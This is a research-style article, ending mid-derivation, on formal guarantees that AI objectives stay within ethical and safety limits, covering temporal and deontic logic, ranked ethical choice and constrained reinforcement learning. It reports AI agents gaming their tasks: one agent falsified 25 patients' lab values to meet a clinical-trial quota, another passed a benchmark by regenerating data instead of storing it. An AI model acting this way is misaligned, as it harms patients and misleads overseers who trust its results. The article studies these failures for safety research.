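# Formal guarantees that an AI system's objective stays within ethical and safety limits

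## What a formal guarantee is and what it would have to cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as a written rule requires. The proof shows that every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system, M, satisfies a formal specification, φ, which defines the acceptable behaviours in a language with exact meaning. Logicians write this as $M \models \varphi$, "M satisfies φ". Engineers have applied the method to processors, compilers, metro control software and operating system kernels. Some AI safety researchers want to apply it to a harder problem, proving that an AI system pursues its objective (the quantity or task people built it to pursue) without breaking ethical and safety limits (the conditions it must respect while doing so).

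Suppose an AI agent orders medicines for a hospital, and its objective is to minimise cost. The managers have written down three limits: critical drugs must never run out, a person must approve any order above £10,000 before it goes out, and no patient record may reach a supplier. They have not written down a fourth limit, that the agent should not leave other hospitals short. During a national shortage, the cheapest way to keep the hospital stocked may be to buy all the available supply early, which could break the unwritten limit while keeping the other three.

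### Origins

Alan Turing gave one of the first proofs about a program on 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, according to the Turing Archive. His program computed the factorial n! using only additions. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces much of the talk. Turing began with the example of a long addition sum. If someone writes down the total of each column, a checker can verify the columns one at a time, in any order. He proposed that programmers do the same by writing assertions about the states the machine can reach.

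Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* redoes the argument with Why3, a modern verification tool. The variable r counts the rounds of the main loop, u holds the running result, and the assertion is that u = r! at the top of every round. This is true at the start, where r = 0 and u = 1. Each round multiplies u by r + 1 (through repeated addition) and then raises r by one, so the assertion remains true. The loop stops when r reaches n, at which point u = n!. The proof covers every n, whereas test runs would cover only the values tried.

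Turing also asked for a proof that the program stops, and suggested finding a quantity that shrinks at every step and cannot shrink forever. In the main loop, n − r is such a quantity.

Turing's talk made little impression. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, notes that the recorded criticism from the audience concerned his use of the word "inductive". Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 turned the same idea into a general method. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed describing programs that run indefinitely with temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually". Model checking, in which a computer searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation, followed in the early 1980s. A costly division error in Intel's Pentium chip in 1994 led chip makers to invest in verification, and by the late 2000s researchers could verify whole systems. *Pre-QED* (2026)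 reports that the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years. It adds that AI agents are now changing how much labor such proofs take by writing proofs that an independent program checks.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised a different worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine too fast for us to interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A proof in Turing's style would not have prevented the bankruptcy, since the machine did exactly what its program required.

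### Proofs, tests and training

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that the field still uses. An execution is an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever). A property is a set of executions, and it holds for a program if it contains every execution the program could produce. A proof that the property holds therefore covers all of the program's possible executions, including those that tests don't sample.

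A clean test record shows only how a system behaved in the cases tested. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models as agents in 40 simulated workplaces, almost half of them in healthcare and clinical trials. Each agent received a role, a set of limits and a performance target that was easier to reach by cheating. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

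Claude had no failures in 80 runs, but these were two versions of each of 40 scenarios, so the statistics rest on 40. If the true failure rate per scenario were p, the chance of passing all 40 would be $(1-p)^{40}$, which stays above 2.5% until p reaches 8.81%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Li and colleagues report. The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of one in twelve, which would be intolerable in a hospital agent. The 8.81% bound also applies only to situations like the ones in the test.

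Training leaves a similar gap. It makes violations less likely, but the network must still generalize from finitely many examples to situations that were not among them. Among safeguards for AI agents, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) likewise distinguishes prompts and learned monitors, which have only an empirical record of resisting attacks, from an enforced policy, which can carry a guarantee under stated assumptions.

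But a proof requires someone to supply the model and the specification, and for programs in general most interesting questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

### Safety, liveness and probability

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, whenever an execution σ violates the property P, there is a moment i after which nothing can repair the damage:

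$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first i states of the execution and β is any continuation. If the agent sends an unsigned order for £12,000 at three o'clock, the violation has happened by then, whatever the agent does afterwards. All three of the hospital's written limits are safety properties in this sense.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the agent eventually fills every ward's request. Formally, a property is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that the whole run, α followed by β, satisfies the property.

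$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

A finite log therefore can't show that a liveness property has been violated. A ward that has waited six months for its medicine may still get it tomorrow. A hospital would rather be promised delivery within 48 hours than delivery eventually. Adding the deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because a later delivery can't undo a missed deadline.

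Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, as they define the term, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The usual notion of a correct program combines the two. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) defines its target as the property that, if the program starts in a permitted state and finishes, its final state meets the requirement. A program that never finishes also meets this definition, so termination has to be proved separately. The same problem arises for AI systems. An agent that does nothing never sends an unsigned order or leaks a record, and violates only the stock limit.

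But can anyone promise that a drug will *never* run out? Factories burn down and epidemics arrive. A more honest limit is probabilistic: the chance that the drug runs out within a year is at most one in a thousand. In symbols,

$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{the execution satisfies } P) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon$$

where ε is the risk the hospital accepts. This is no longer a set of executions of the kind Alpern and Schneider studied. It constrains how probability spreads over all the executions together, and one bad year does not refute it. The model now also has to contain probabilities, which somebody has to estimate, and the proof is worth no more than those estimates.

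### Where a guarantee can fail although the proof is correct

**The formula differs from what people meant.** If the agent needs £18,000 worth of antibiotics, it might place two orders of £9,000. Neither order exceeds the threshold, so the formula holds, but the managers are furious. The agent might also never send a patient's file, but order a single dose of a drug that treats one rare disease for delivery to a named ward, which could reveal the patient's diagnosis. A proof about the written limits also doesn't cover the unwritten one about other hospitals.

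*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) calls this the requirement gap and gives a real example. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test. Because the benchmark's values were predictable, the agent regenerated them when they were requested instead of storing them, and no written requirement said that the program had to store data.

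The problem is worse when an agent writes its own specification, because it can restrict the theorem to an easy case. *Pre-QED* predicts that this will become the dominant risk as proofs become easier to produce, with people seeing the word "verified" on a software library when the theorem covers only one sequence of calls.

**The model does not match the world.** McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, imagined a program that directs aircraft to land. One specification, which concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, is that it clears a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification is that the planes land safely, which depends on sensors, radios and whether pilots obey instructions. Whether the program meets that one becomes a mathematical question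 only within a theory of how pilots and planes behave.

The hospital's limits divide the same way. "No order above £10,000 without sign-off" concerns only what the agent sends, provided that the sign-off record is genuine, while "A critical drug never runs out" also depends on suppliers, lorries and patients. To prove the second limit, one must add a model of the environment, E, and show that M working within E satisfies φ. If E assumes delivery within three days and a port closure makes a delivery late, the drug can run out even though the theorem is still true.

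This difficulty is old, but AI makes it worse. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) observed that engineers verify ordinary software against a fixed and known machine, whereas AI systems act in environments that their designers know only in part. Under the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, proofs would still depend on assumptions about the environment, but an explicit model of the world would state them.

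**The proof is about a model of the system, which differs from the system that runs.** Turing's proof had this flaw. The machine he had in mind stored numbers in 40 binary digits, and he mentioned in passing that he was ignoring the condition that the answer be less than $2^{40}$. The proof holds for every n, but the machine could not store 15!, which is about 1.3 trillion, because $2^{40}$ is about 1.1 trillion.

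McCarthy noted that a proved program can also go wrong because the hardware fails, the manual misdescribes the hardware, or the compiler or proof checker has a bug. *Containment Verification* (2026) is a current example of a proof with such limits. It proves that a boundary around an AI agent enforces a safety rule, but the theorem is about an abstract state machine and is "not relative to the running Python". It leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware, and it assumes that the agent can act only through the boundary.

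Krentsel and colleagues count this last mismatch as part of the model gap, but it seems worth treating separately because the remedy differs. Engineers can shrink it with more verification, as they did when they built a compiler proven correct, but they can't find out whether a supplier delivers on time by working on compilers.

A sound proof closes the gap that tests leave open, where the system breaks the written requirement on an execution that the model includes but nobody tried. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other gaps are closed in an open, changing world. They present this as an argument, not a theorem, and it has much less force for a narrow component, such as code that compares an order's price with £10,000.

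### Keeping to an objective and respecting limits

A proof that an AI system faithfully pursues its objective does not prove that the objective stays within ethical and safety limits. In one scenario from Li and colleagues, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. Of the 55 patients in the database, 30 qualified and 25 had a laboratory value just above the cut-off. The agent, running on the model Minimax-M2.7, faithfully pursued its target by overwriting the 25 records with invented values.

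An agent can also stay within its limits while pursuing the wrong objective. Suppose the medicine-ordering agent learned its job from five years of records in which one supplier was always the cheapest. "Buy at the lowest cost" and "buy from that supplier" then produce identical orders until the supplier raises its prices above a competitor's. An agent that had learned the second rule would keep buying there, while still keeping the shelves full, getting the proper sign-offs and leaking no records. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system performs competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

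One could also try to prove the claim about the objective. The weaker version says that no other permitted policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions) would cost less. This covers every alternative policy, so a record of what the agent did cannot settle it alone. The stronger version says that the agent aims for low cost, in new situations as well as familiar ones. If programmers wrote the agent by hand, an inspector might find the line of code that compares prices. A trained neural network, however, consists of millions or billions of numbers. The cost measure was part of the training procedure, and nothing guarantees that the finished network contains a copy of it.

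Language-model agents receive a written objective in their prompt, but the prompt is an input to the network and does not force it to comply. The agents that Li and colleagues tested also had their limits in the prompt. Many of the models judged their own runs unethical when asked afterwards, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the violations.

Wiener noticed a version of this in 1960, in learning machines that played draughts. He warned that when a machine's programming is automated, the people who design and run it can lose track of how it reaches its conclusions and of the "real tactical intentions" behind its moves. This is why limits are easier to prove things about than objectives. A formula about limits can refer to orders, prices and signatures, which anyone can observe from outside, but nobody yet knows what a formula about a trained network's objective should refer to.

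## Writing ethical and safety limits in logic

To prove that the hospital's agent stays within its limits, each limit must first be written as a formula. Linear temporal logic, which Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs, suits rules about order and time. Its formulas take statements that are true or false at each step of a run, such as "the agent sends a large order", and combine them with "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and a few operators about the future.

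| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $G\,\varphi$ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step | $G\,\neg\mathit{record}$: the agent never sends a patient record |
| $F\,\varphi$ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | $F\,\mathit{delivered}$: the medicine arrives at some point |
| $X\,\varphi$ (next) | φ holds at the next step | $X\,\mathit{logged}$: the log has an entry one step later |
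| $\varphi\;U\;\psi$ (until) | ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it | $\neg\mathit{large}\;U\;\mathit{approve}$: no large order until approval |

The privacy limit is the first example in the table. The approval limit looks like the last one, but that formula is wrong in two ways. "Until" includes a promise that approval does come, so if the agent never needs a large order and nobody ever approves one, the formula is false. Logicians fix this with a weaker operator, W, which also allows φ to hold forever. This turns the limit into a safety property. However, $\neg\mathit{large}\;W\;\mathit{approve}$ still restrains only the first large order. Once a manager has approved an order for £12,000 in January, the agent may send £50,000 orders for the rest of the year. To demand a fresh approval each time, the formula has to start again after every large order:

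$$(\neg\mathit{large}\;W\;\mathit{approve})\;\wedge\;G\big(\mathit{large}\rightarrow X(\neg\mathit{large}\;W\;\mathit{approve})\big)$$

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), a proposal for building ethical rules into the development of AI systems, suggests a pattern that is easier to read: always, if the action is dangerous, then *authorized* is true. A small separate program tracks whether *authorized* is true. That program would have to reset *authorized* to false after each order, or the January approval would apply to every later order.

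A model checker decides such formulas by searching a finite graph. Each node is a state of the agent and its surroundings, labeled with the plain statements that are true there, and each arrow is a possible step. To check $G\,\neg\mathit{record}$, the program begins at the starting states and follows every arrow until it finds no new states. If it finds a state where *record* is true, it prints the path that led there as a counterexample. Otherwise, the formula holds for all runs, including infinite ones, because every run stays inside the states the program has already searched.

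The approval limit depends on history, so the checker adds a small memory with two settings, "waiting for approval" and "approved", and searches all reachable pairs of state and memory. Suppose the ordering software resends an order when the network fails. The search would find the path *draft, approve, send, time-out, send*, in which the second order goes out with the memory back at "waiting". The weaker formula would have allowed this path. For an "eventually" formula, a counterexample is a path into a loop in which the required event never happens.

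The method's main difficulty is the number of states, which can double with each added yes-or-no variable. Thirty such variables give up to about a billion states.

The stock limit needs probabilistic temporal logic, which can express "with probability at least 0.999, the stock stays above zero for 30 days":

$$P_{\ge 0.999}\,[\,G^{\le 30}\;\mathit{stock}>0\,]$$

The superscript limits "always" to the next 30 steps, here days, and the P operator compares the total probability of the runs that satisfy the bracket with the threshold. Every arrow in the graph now carries a probability. If the agent's policy is fixed, chance alone decides what happens next, and the checker can work backwards from the last day. Let $p_k(s)$ be the probability that the stock lasts k more days from state s, and $T(s,s')$ the probability of moving from s to s′ in a day. Then $p_k(s)=0$ if the stock in s is zero.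 In every other state, $p_0(s)=1$ and

$$p_k(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,s')\;p_{k-1}(s')$$

The formula is true if $p_{30}$ is at least 0.999 in the starting state. If the drug has a one in 10,000 chance of running out each day, it lasts the month with probability $0.9999^{30}$, about 0.997, and the formula is false. For the formula to be true, the daily risk would have to be at most about one in 30,000, but the hospital's five years of records cover only about 1,800 days.

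### Obligations and Chisholm's paradox

These formulas describe what the agent does. Once a record has gone out, $G\,\neg\mathit{record}$ is false and doesn't specify what the agent should do next. The hospital would want a rule for this case too, such as one requiring a breach notice to the patient. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) argues, partly for this reason, that temporal logic alone is the wrong tool for reasoning about obligations.

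One paper proposes a logic in which an agent ought to do whatever its best available choices have in common, and applies it to Intel's safety rules for self-driving cars.

Deontic logic adds operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition. In its standard version, $O\varphi$ is true if φ holds in every ideal world, meaning every way things could go in which everyone does their duty. $P\varphi$ is short for $\neg O\neg\varphi$, so φ is permissible if it holds in at least one ideal world, and φ is forbidden if $O\neg\varphi$. The logic assumes that at least one ideal world exists. Two rules follow:

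$$O(\varphi\rightarrow\psi)\rightarrow(O\varphi\rightarrow O\psi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad O\varphi\rightarrow\neg O\neg\varphi$$

The left-hand rule carries an obligation from the antecedent of an implication to its consequent. The right-hand rule excludes contradictory duties, since φ and its negation can't both hold in the same ideal world.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic fails to handle duties that arise when someone neglects another duty. Let *d* mean that the hospital's agent discloses a record, and let *n* mean that it sends a breach notice.

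1. The agent ought not to disclose a record: $O\neg d$.
2. It ought to be that, if the agent does not disclose, it sends no notice (a false alarm would frighten patients): $O(\neg d\rightarrow\neg n)$.
3. If the agent does disclose, it ought to send a notice: $d\rightarrow On$.
4. The agent discloses: $d$.

These statements are compatible in English, and most hospitals would accept the first three, but in this logic they lead to a contradiction. Lines 1 and 2 give $O\neg n$ by the rule about implications. Lines 3 and 4 give $On$, which implies $\neg O\neg n$ by the rule against contradictory duties. The agent therefore both has and does not have a duty to keep quiet.

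This matters in practice because in classical logic a contradiction implies every formula. A theorem prover loaded with the four lines could "prove" that the agent may send any order. The rule book would become useless at the first leak, when the hospital most needs it.

Rewriting the lines doesn't help much. If line 2 becomes $\neg d\rightarrow O\neg n$, the contradiction disappears, but the new line is true only because the agent did disclose, so it adds nothing to line 4. If line 3 becomes $O(d\rightarrow n)$, it follows from line 1 alone, because no ideal world contains a disclosure. But $O(d\rightarrow\neg n)$ also follows, so the formula no longer gives the agent a reason to notify the patient rather than hide the leak.

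Later logics treat conditional obligation as a basic notion, written $O(n\mid d)$ and read "given disclosure, the agent ought to notify". They rank worlds from better to worse, and $O(n\mid d)$ is true if the best worlds with a disclosure also contain a notice. The best worlds overall contain neither a disclosure nor a notice. Lines 1 to 3 are then all true on a single ranking, and line 4 causes no contradiction because these logics do not generally allow the step from $O(n\mid d)$ and $d$ to a plain $On$. But once an agent has leaked a record, the logic must also determine what it ought to do now. José Carmo and Andrew Jones therefore distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones, which take into account what the agent can no longer change.

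Another remedy is to attach times to the duties. The agent ought not to disclose before the leak, and it ought to notify after the leak. This works here, but it fails when both duties apply at the same time, as when a supplier's website ought to hold no patient records and ought to encrypt any it does hold.

Software for these logics exists, although *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) noted that few tools had been implemented. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that automates a range of deontic logics that withstand paradoxes like Chisholm's. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines duties and time in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that can handle rules with exceptions. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* offers one algorithm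 that checks whether a trained agent has the obligations its designers want, and another that modifies its policy if it doesn't.

### Agents that rank their options

Another approach is to rank ethical violations instead of deriving duties. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to an unmanned aircraft. The agent has a list of ethical principles, ranked by how serious it is to violate them, and all of them apply at once. When its normal plans run out, it gets new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the principles it might violate. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it compares the number of violations, starting with the most serious.

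An earlier paper by the same team, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, works through an example in which the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on the runway. The agent turns left, which risks damaging the aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right would risk damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff (rank 3), and going straight on would risk hitting another aircraft with people on board (rank 4).

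The team then used a model checker, AJPF, to prove that the agent picks, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that if the agent violates a principle, every other option was worse. AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out, and this removes one of the gaps between model and system. Its temporal logic has an extra operator for "the agent believes", which is why the theorem is about beliefs. If the agent wrongly believes that a field is empty, it can land on a crowd without violating the theorem.

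Drechsler and Plump's system compares options in much the same way, in a short program in the language C. Every ethical property i has a priority $\pi_i$ and a test $v_i(a)$, which is 1 if action a violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. For each priority level Π the program counts the violations:

$$V_\Pi(a)=\sum_{i:\,\pi_i=\Pi}v_i(a)$$

These counts, listed from the highest priority to the lowest, form the action's violation vector. To compare two actions, the program finds the highest priority level at which their counts differ and prefers the action with fewer violations there. Suppose a supplier will release an emergency drug only if it receives the patient's details. With Drechsler and Plump's example priorities, refusing violates "avoid serious harm" (priority 90) and disclosing violates "privacy" (priority 40), so the agent discloses the details, and the privacy rule doesn't need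 an emergency exception.

That would break the hospital's limit. The managers could prevent it by marking privacy as a hard rule, because the program rejects any action that violates a hard rule if some alternative violates none. The patient would then go without the drug.

If two actions have identical vectors, the program reports that it can't decide, and a person can step in. This seems clearly better than picking one at random without telling anyone. But the tests record whether an action violates a property, not how badly. With a single privacy test, sending one patient's record and sending ten thousand produce the same vector, so the program would report a tie even though any manager would see a difference. Dennis and colleagues also left out degrees of violation.

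Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, build the ethics into the model instead. They modelled an unmanned aircraft that has to get past obstacles and take off, and labelled its actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. An algorithm deleted the steps that involved a forbidden action, and they used the model checker NuSMV to answer questions about the rest. With up to 40 obstacles, each question took less than 0.12 seconds.

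This is fast, but five of the six questions were whether *some* path exists, for example one on which the aircraft eventually takes off. A yes shows that an acceptable course of action is available, but not that the aircraft will choose it. And since the algorithm has already removed the forbidden steps, the checker can't detect that the aircraft would take one. The result is mainly useful for checking that the rules let the aircraft do its job.

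### Who decides whether a predicate is true?

All these systems rely on predicates, statements such as "this action violates autonomy" that are true or false of an action. The logic determines what follows from the predicates, but their truth values have to come from elsewhere. In the brake-failure prototype, the programmers wrote the plans and their ethical labels by hand. So one could object that the hard ethical judgement is made before the proof begins.

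In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) added temporal operators to standard deontic logic. They wrote five ethical rules for COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and five for a system that approves loans. They then used Z3, a program that checks whether formulas can be true together, to compare the rules with recorded decisions from two real datasets. COMPAS failed three rules and the loan system failed two.

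One of the failed COMPAS rules was meant to forbid labelling people as likely reoffenders because of sensitive attributes. The formula is $\neg P(\eta\rightarrow\sigma)$ for every defendant, where σ means that the system gives the label. The predicate η is supposed to mean "the system considers sensitive attributes", but in the data it is true whenever the defendant is African-American. By the logic's own definitions,

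$$\neg P(\eta\rightarrow\sigma)\;\equiv\;O\neg(\eta\rightarrow\sigma)\;\equiv\;O(\eta\wedge\neg\sigma)$$

Under a literal reading of the rule, every defendant ought to be African-American and ought not to receive the label. The matching rule for loans is even worse, because under it every applicant ought to be a woman whose application the system rejects. No fair system could satisfy either rule on a realistic dataset, so these failures are not evidence of discrimination.

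The passes are no more reassuring. The loan system satisfied the rule that rejected applicants may appeal, but the predicate for "may appeal" is true exactly when the system has rejected the application, so the system would pass even if the bank had no appeals process. Priya T.V. and Rao caution that they checked recorded decisions, not the inner workings of the models, and that they make no claims about the deployed systems. The predicates would have the same problem even if they had checked the models themselves.

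The objection barely applies to the price threshold. It is harder to decide whether a message contains a patient record, as the order for a single dose of a rare drug showed. Philosophers argue about questions such as whether a message violates someone's autonomy, and "never violate autonomy" is a trivial formula once someone has answered that question.

People sometimes set out ethical requirements openly before writing them in logic. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) concerns a study that uses financial data to research mental health. It drew its requirements from an ethics review and a data protection assessment, then turned them into obligations and prohibitions.

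Drechsler and Plump accept most of the objection. In their example, an assistant can either steer a user with misleading emotional pressure or present the facts and let the user decide. Their program selects the honest option only if the description it receives marks the other as manipulative. If the description is wrong, a formally correct decision can still be a bad one. They reply that the guarantee was always conditional, just as a proof about a computer chip depends on the model of the chip. They also argue that people can inspect an explicit ethical model, so those who disagree about which ethics to encode can at least see what they disagree about.

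This is a good reply as far as the rules are concerned. In the paper's example table, non-discrimination is the only hard rule, while protection of life is an ordinary property with priority 100. A reader can see that the program would endanger a life if the only alternative were to discriminate. The table is only an illustration, but a hospital could spot the problem and change it quickly.

But people can read a rule and still miss its consequences. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that had to get people out during a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, which, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The programmers had given "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. People needed the lights to see their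 way out, so turning them on counted as a bad means to a good end, and the house would not evacuate people.

The developers of that system couldn't agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, so that the lights are no longer bad. This would reverse the verdict by changing where the −1 is assigned, even though the facts of the fire and the ethical principle would stay the same. They conclude that it is not enough for the people concerned to approve the rules, and recommend also checking specific scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night. These checks cover only the scenarios that somebody thinks of.

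Verifying a system's ethical reasoning doesn't verify the labels it reasons from. In another system that Dennis and Fisher describe, a robot ranked its options by Asimov's laws of robotics. A model checker tried every possible combination of labels on two or three options, and the robot always ranked the options correctly. The proof covers every possible labelling, so it holds even when the labels are wrong.

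Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, want to prove the ethics itself by building on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that any agent that acts for a purpose contradicts itself unless it respects the freedom and well-being of others. They cite a computer-checked version of the argument, but the check doesn't show that the premises are true. Even if they are, the proof doesn't enable an agent to recognise which of its actions damage someone's freedom or well-being.

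In a system that deals with ordinary language, a trained classifier would probably have to recognise harms such as manipulation. People can't inspect the classifier the way they can inspect the priority table. If it misses one manipulative message in a hundred, it labels that message harmless, and the verified reasoner, applying its rules correctly, approves it.

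## Joining an objective to its limits

Even a perfectly written limit does not specify how much of the objective an agent should give up to respect it. Suppose the hospital's agent can follow one of three ordering policies. Policy A keeps large reserves, saves £100,000 a year and never lets a critical drug run out. Policy B saves £120,000 a year but has a 1% chance of letting one run out during the year. Policy C saves £150,000 but has a 5% chance. Designers can combine savings and risk with a weighted sum, a constraint or a strict priority, and the choice of method can change which policy the agent follows.

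### Weighted sums, constraints and strict priority

All three methods can start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which an agent chooses step by step. Here each action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a) and also a cost c(s, a). A policy π then has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

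The discount factor γ, usually below 1, makes later steps count for less. In the example, $J_R$ is the saving in thousands of pounds. $J_C$ is the chance of a stock-out, if the model assigns an undiscounted cost of 1 only the first time a drug runs out.

A weighted sum subtracts the cost at a fixed rate w, so the agent maximises $J_R(\pi)-w\,J_C(\pi)$.

| Policy | Saving | Chance of stock-out | Score at w = 500 | Score at w = 1,000 | Score at w = 3,000 |
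|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| B | 120 | 0.01 | 115 | **110** | 90 |
| C | 150 | 0.05 | **125** | 100 | 0 |

The weight is the price of a stock-out, in thousands of pounds. A price below £750,000 selects C, one between £750,000 and £2 million selects B, and a higher one selects A. Managers who can't say whether a stock-out is as bad as losing £700,000 or £800,000 therefore don't know whether they will get C or B.

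A constrained MDP replaces the price with a ceiling d:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. If the hospital sets d at 0.02, B satisfies the limit and C doesn't, but the best solution is for the agent to pick B with probability 75% and C with probability 25%. The risk is then 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the expected saving is 127.5. More generally, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) notes that in a finite model with a single constraint, some optimal policy is a random mixture of two deterministic ones.

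The agent uses all the permitted risk because it gains nothing by staying below the limit, so 2% becomes the norm even if managers meant it as a worst case. In one draw out of four, the hospital gets a policy that would break the limit if the agent always followed it.

To solve a constrained MDP, programmers usually turn the ceiling back into a price and let an algorithm find it. The price λ is called a Lagrange multiplier:

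$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc, which standard methods can solve. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) then uses the typical update: if the current policy exceeds the limit, λ goes up, and otherwise it goes down. With step size η,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

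In the example, the highest value of L that any policy achieves at price λ is

$$g(\lambda)=\max\,(100+0.02\lambda,\;\;120+0.01\lambda,\;\;150-0.03\lambda)$$

This function is lowest at λ = 750, where it equals 127.5, the best saving under the limit. Mathematicians call this equality strong duality. But B and C tie at this λ, so the agent has no reason to mix them 75 to 25. With a step size of 1,000, a round in which the agent follows C raises λ by 30, and a round with B lowers it by 10. Training therefore keeps switching between the two, with about three rounds of B for every round of C. The average over many rounds meets the limit, but the policy in any one round is either B or C.

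A lexicographic order ranks safety first and counts savings only among policies that tie on safety. Policy π beats π′ if

$$J_C(\pi)<J_C(\pi')\quad\text{or}\quad J_C(\pi)=J_C(\pi')\;\text{and}\;J_R(\pi)>J_R(\pi')$$

This always selects A, even if B's risk is one in a billion and B saves enough money to build a hospital. Absolute priority is even more expensive in reality, because no policy has zero risk. If a second warehouse cuts the risk from 0.0010 to 0.0009, the agent must buy it, and then a third. Savings hardly ever influence the decision, because two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal. Drechsler and Plump's program from the previous section avoids this problem because it counts violations in whole numbers, so ties are common. For probabilities, one fix is to treat all policies with a risk below 0.02 as tied, but this turns the order back into a constrained MDP.

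A weighted sum can give the same result as strict priority if the weight is large enough. In the example, any w above 2,000 selects A. This works because savings can't exceed 150 and B's risk is one percentage point above A's. If savings had no upper bound, or if policies existed with risks arbitrarily close to A's, no finite weight would be enough.

### Limits on averages and limits on every run

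The constraint $J_C\le d$ concerns an average. For stock-outs this does little harm, since the cost is either 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of a violation. When costs differ in size, a good average can hide terrible cases. If patients may wait one day on average for a drug, 5% of them could wait 20 days while the rest wait not at all. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove the general version of this. They propose limiting the share of cases that exceed a threshold τ instead:

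$$\Pr(\text{cost}>\tau)\le\alpha$$

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) object in *Every Sample Counts* that limits of this type treat all violations alike, so the worst 5% could be arbitrarily bad. They give each case its own limit and multiplier, and loosen a limit only where the benefit justifies a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. This seems better for waiting times, where 20 days is much worse than two. For leaked records, the size of the violation matters less, and the managers would mainly want to know how often leaks happen.

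The multiplier method can also break down when the limit no longer concerns a total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost in a run. In its example, an agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, after which it faces the same choice again. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit is 0.4. If the agent stops with probability p at each step, its expected peak cost is 0.5(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.2. At p = 0.2 the agent earns

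$$\frac{8-4p}{0.1+0.9p}\approx 25.7$$

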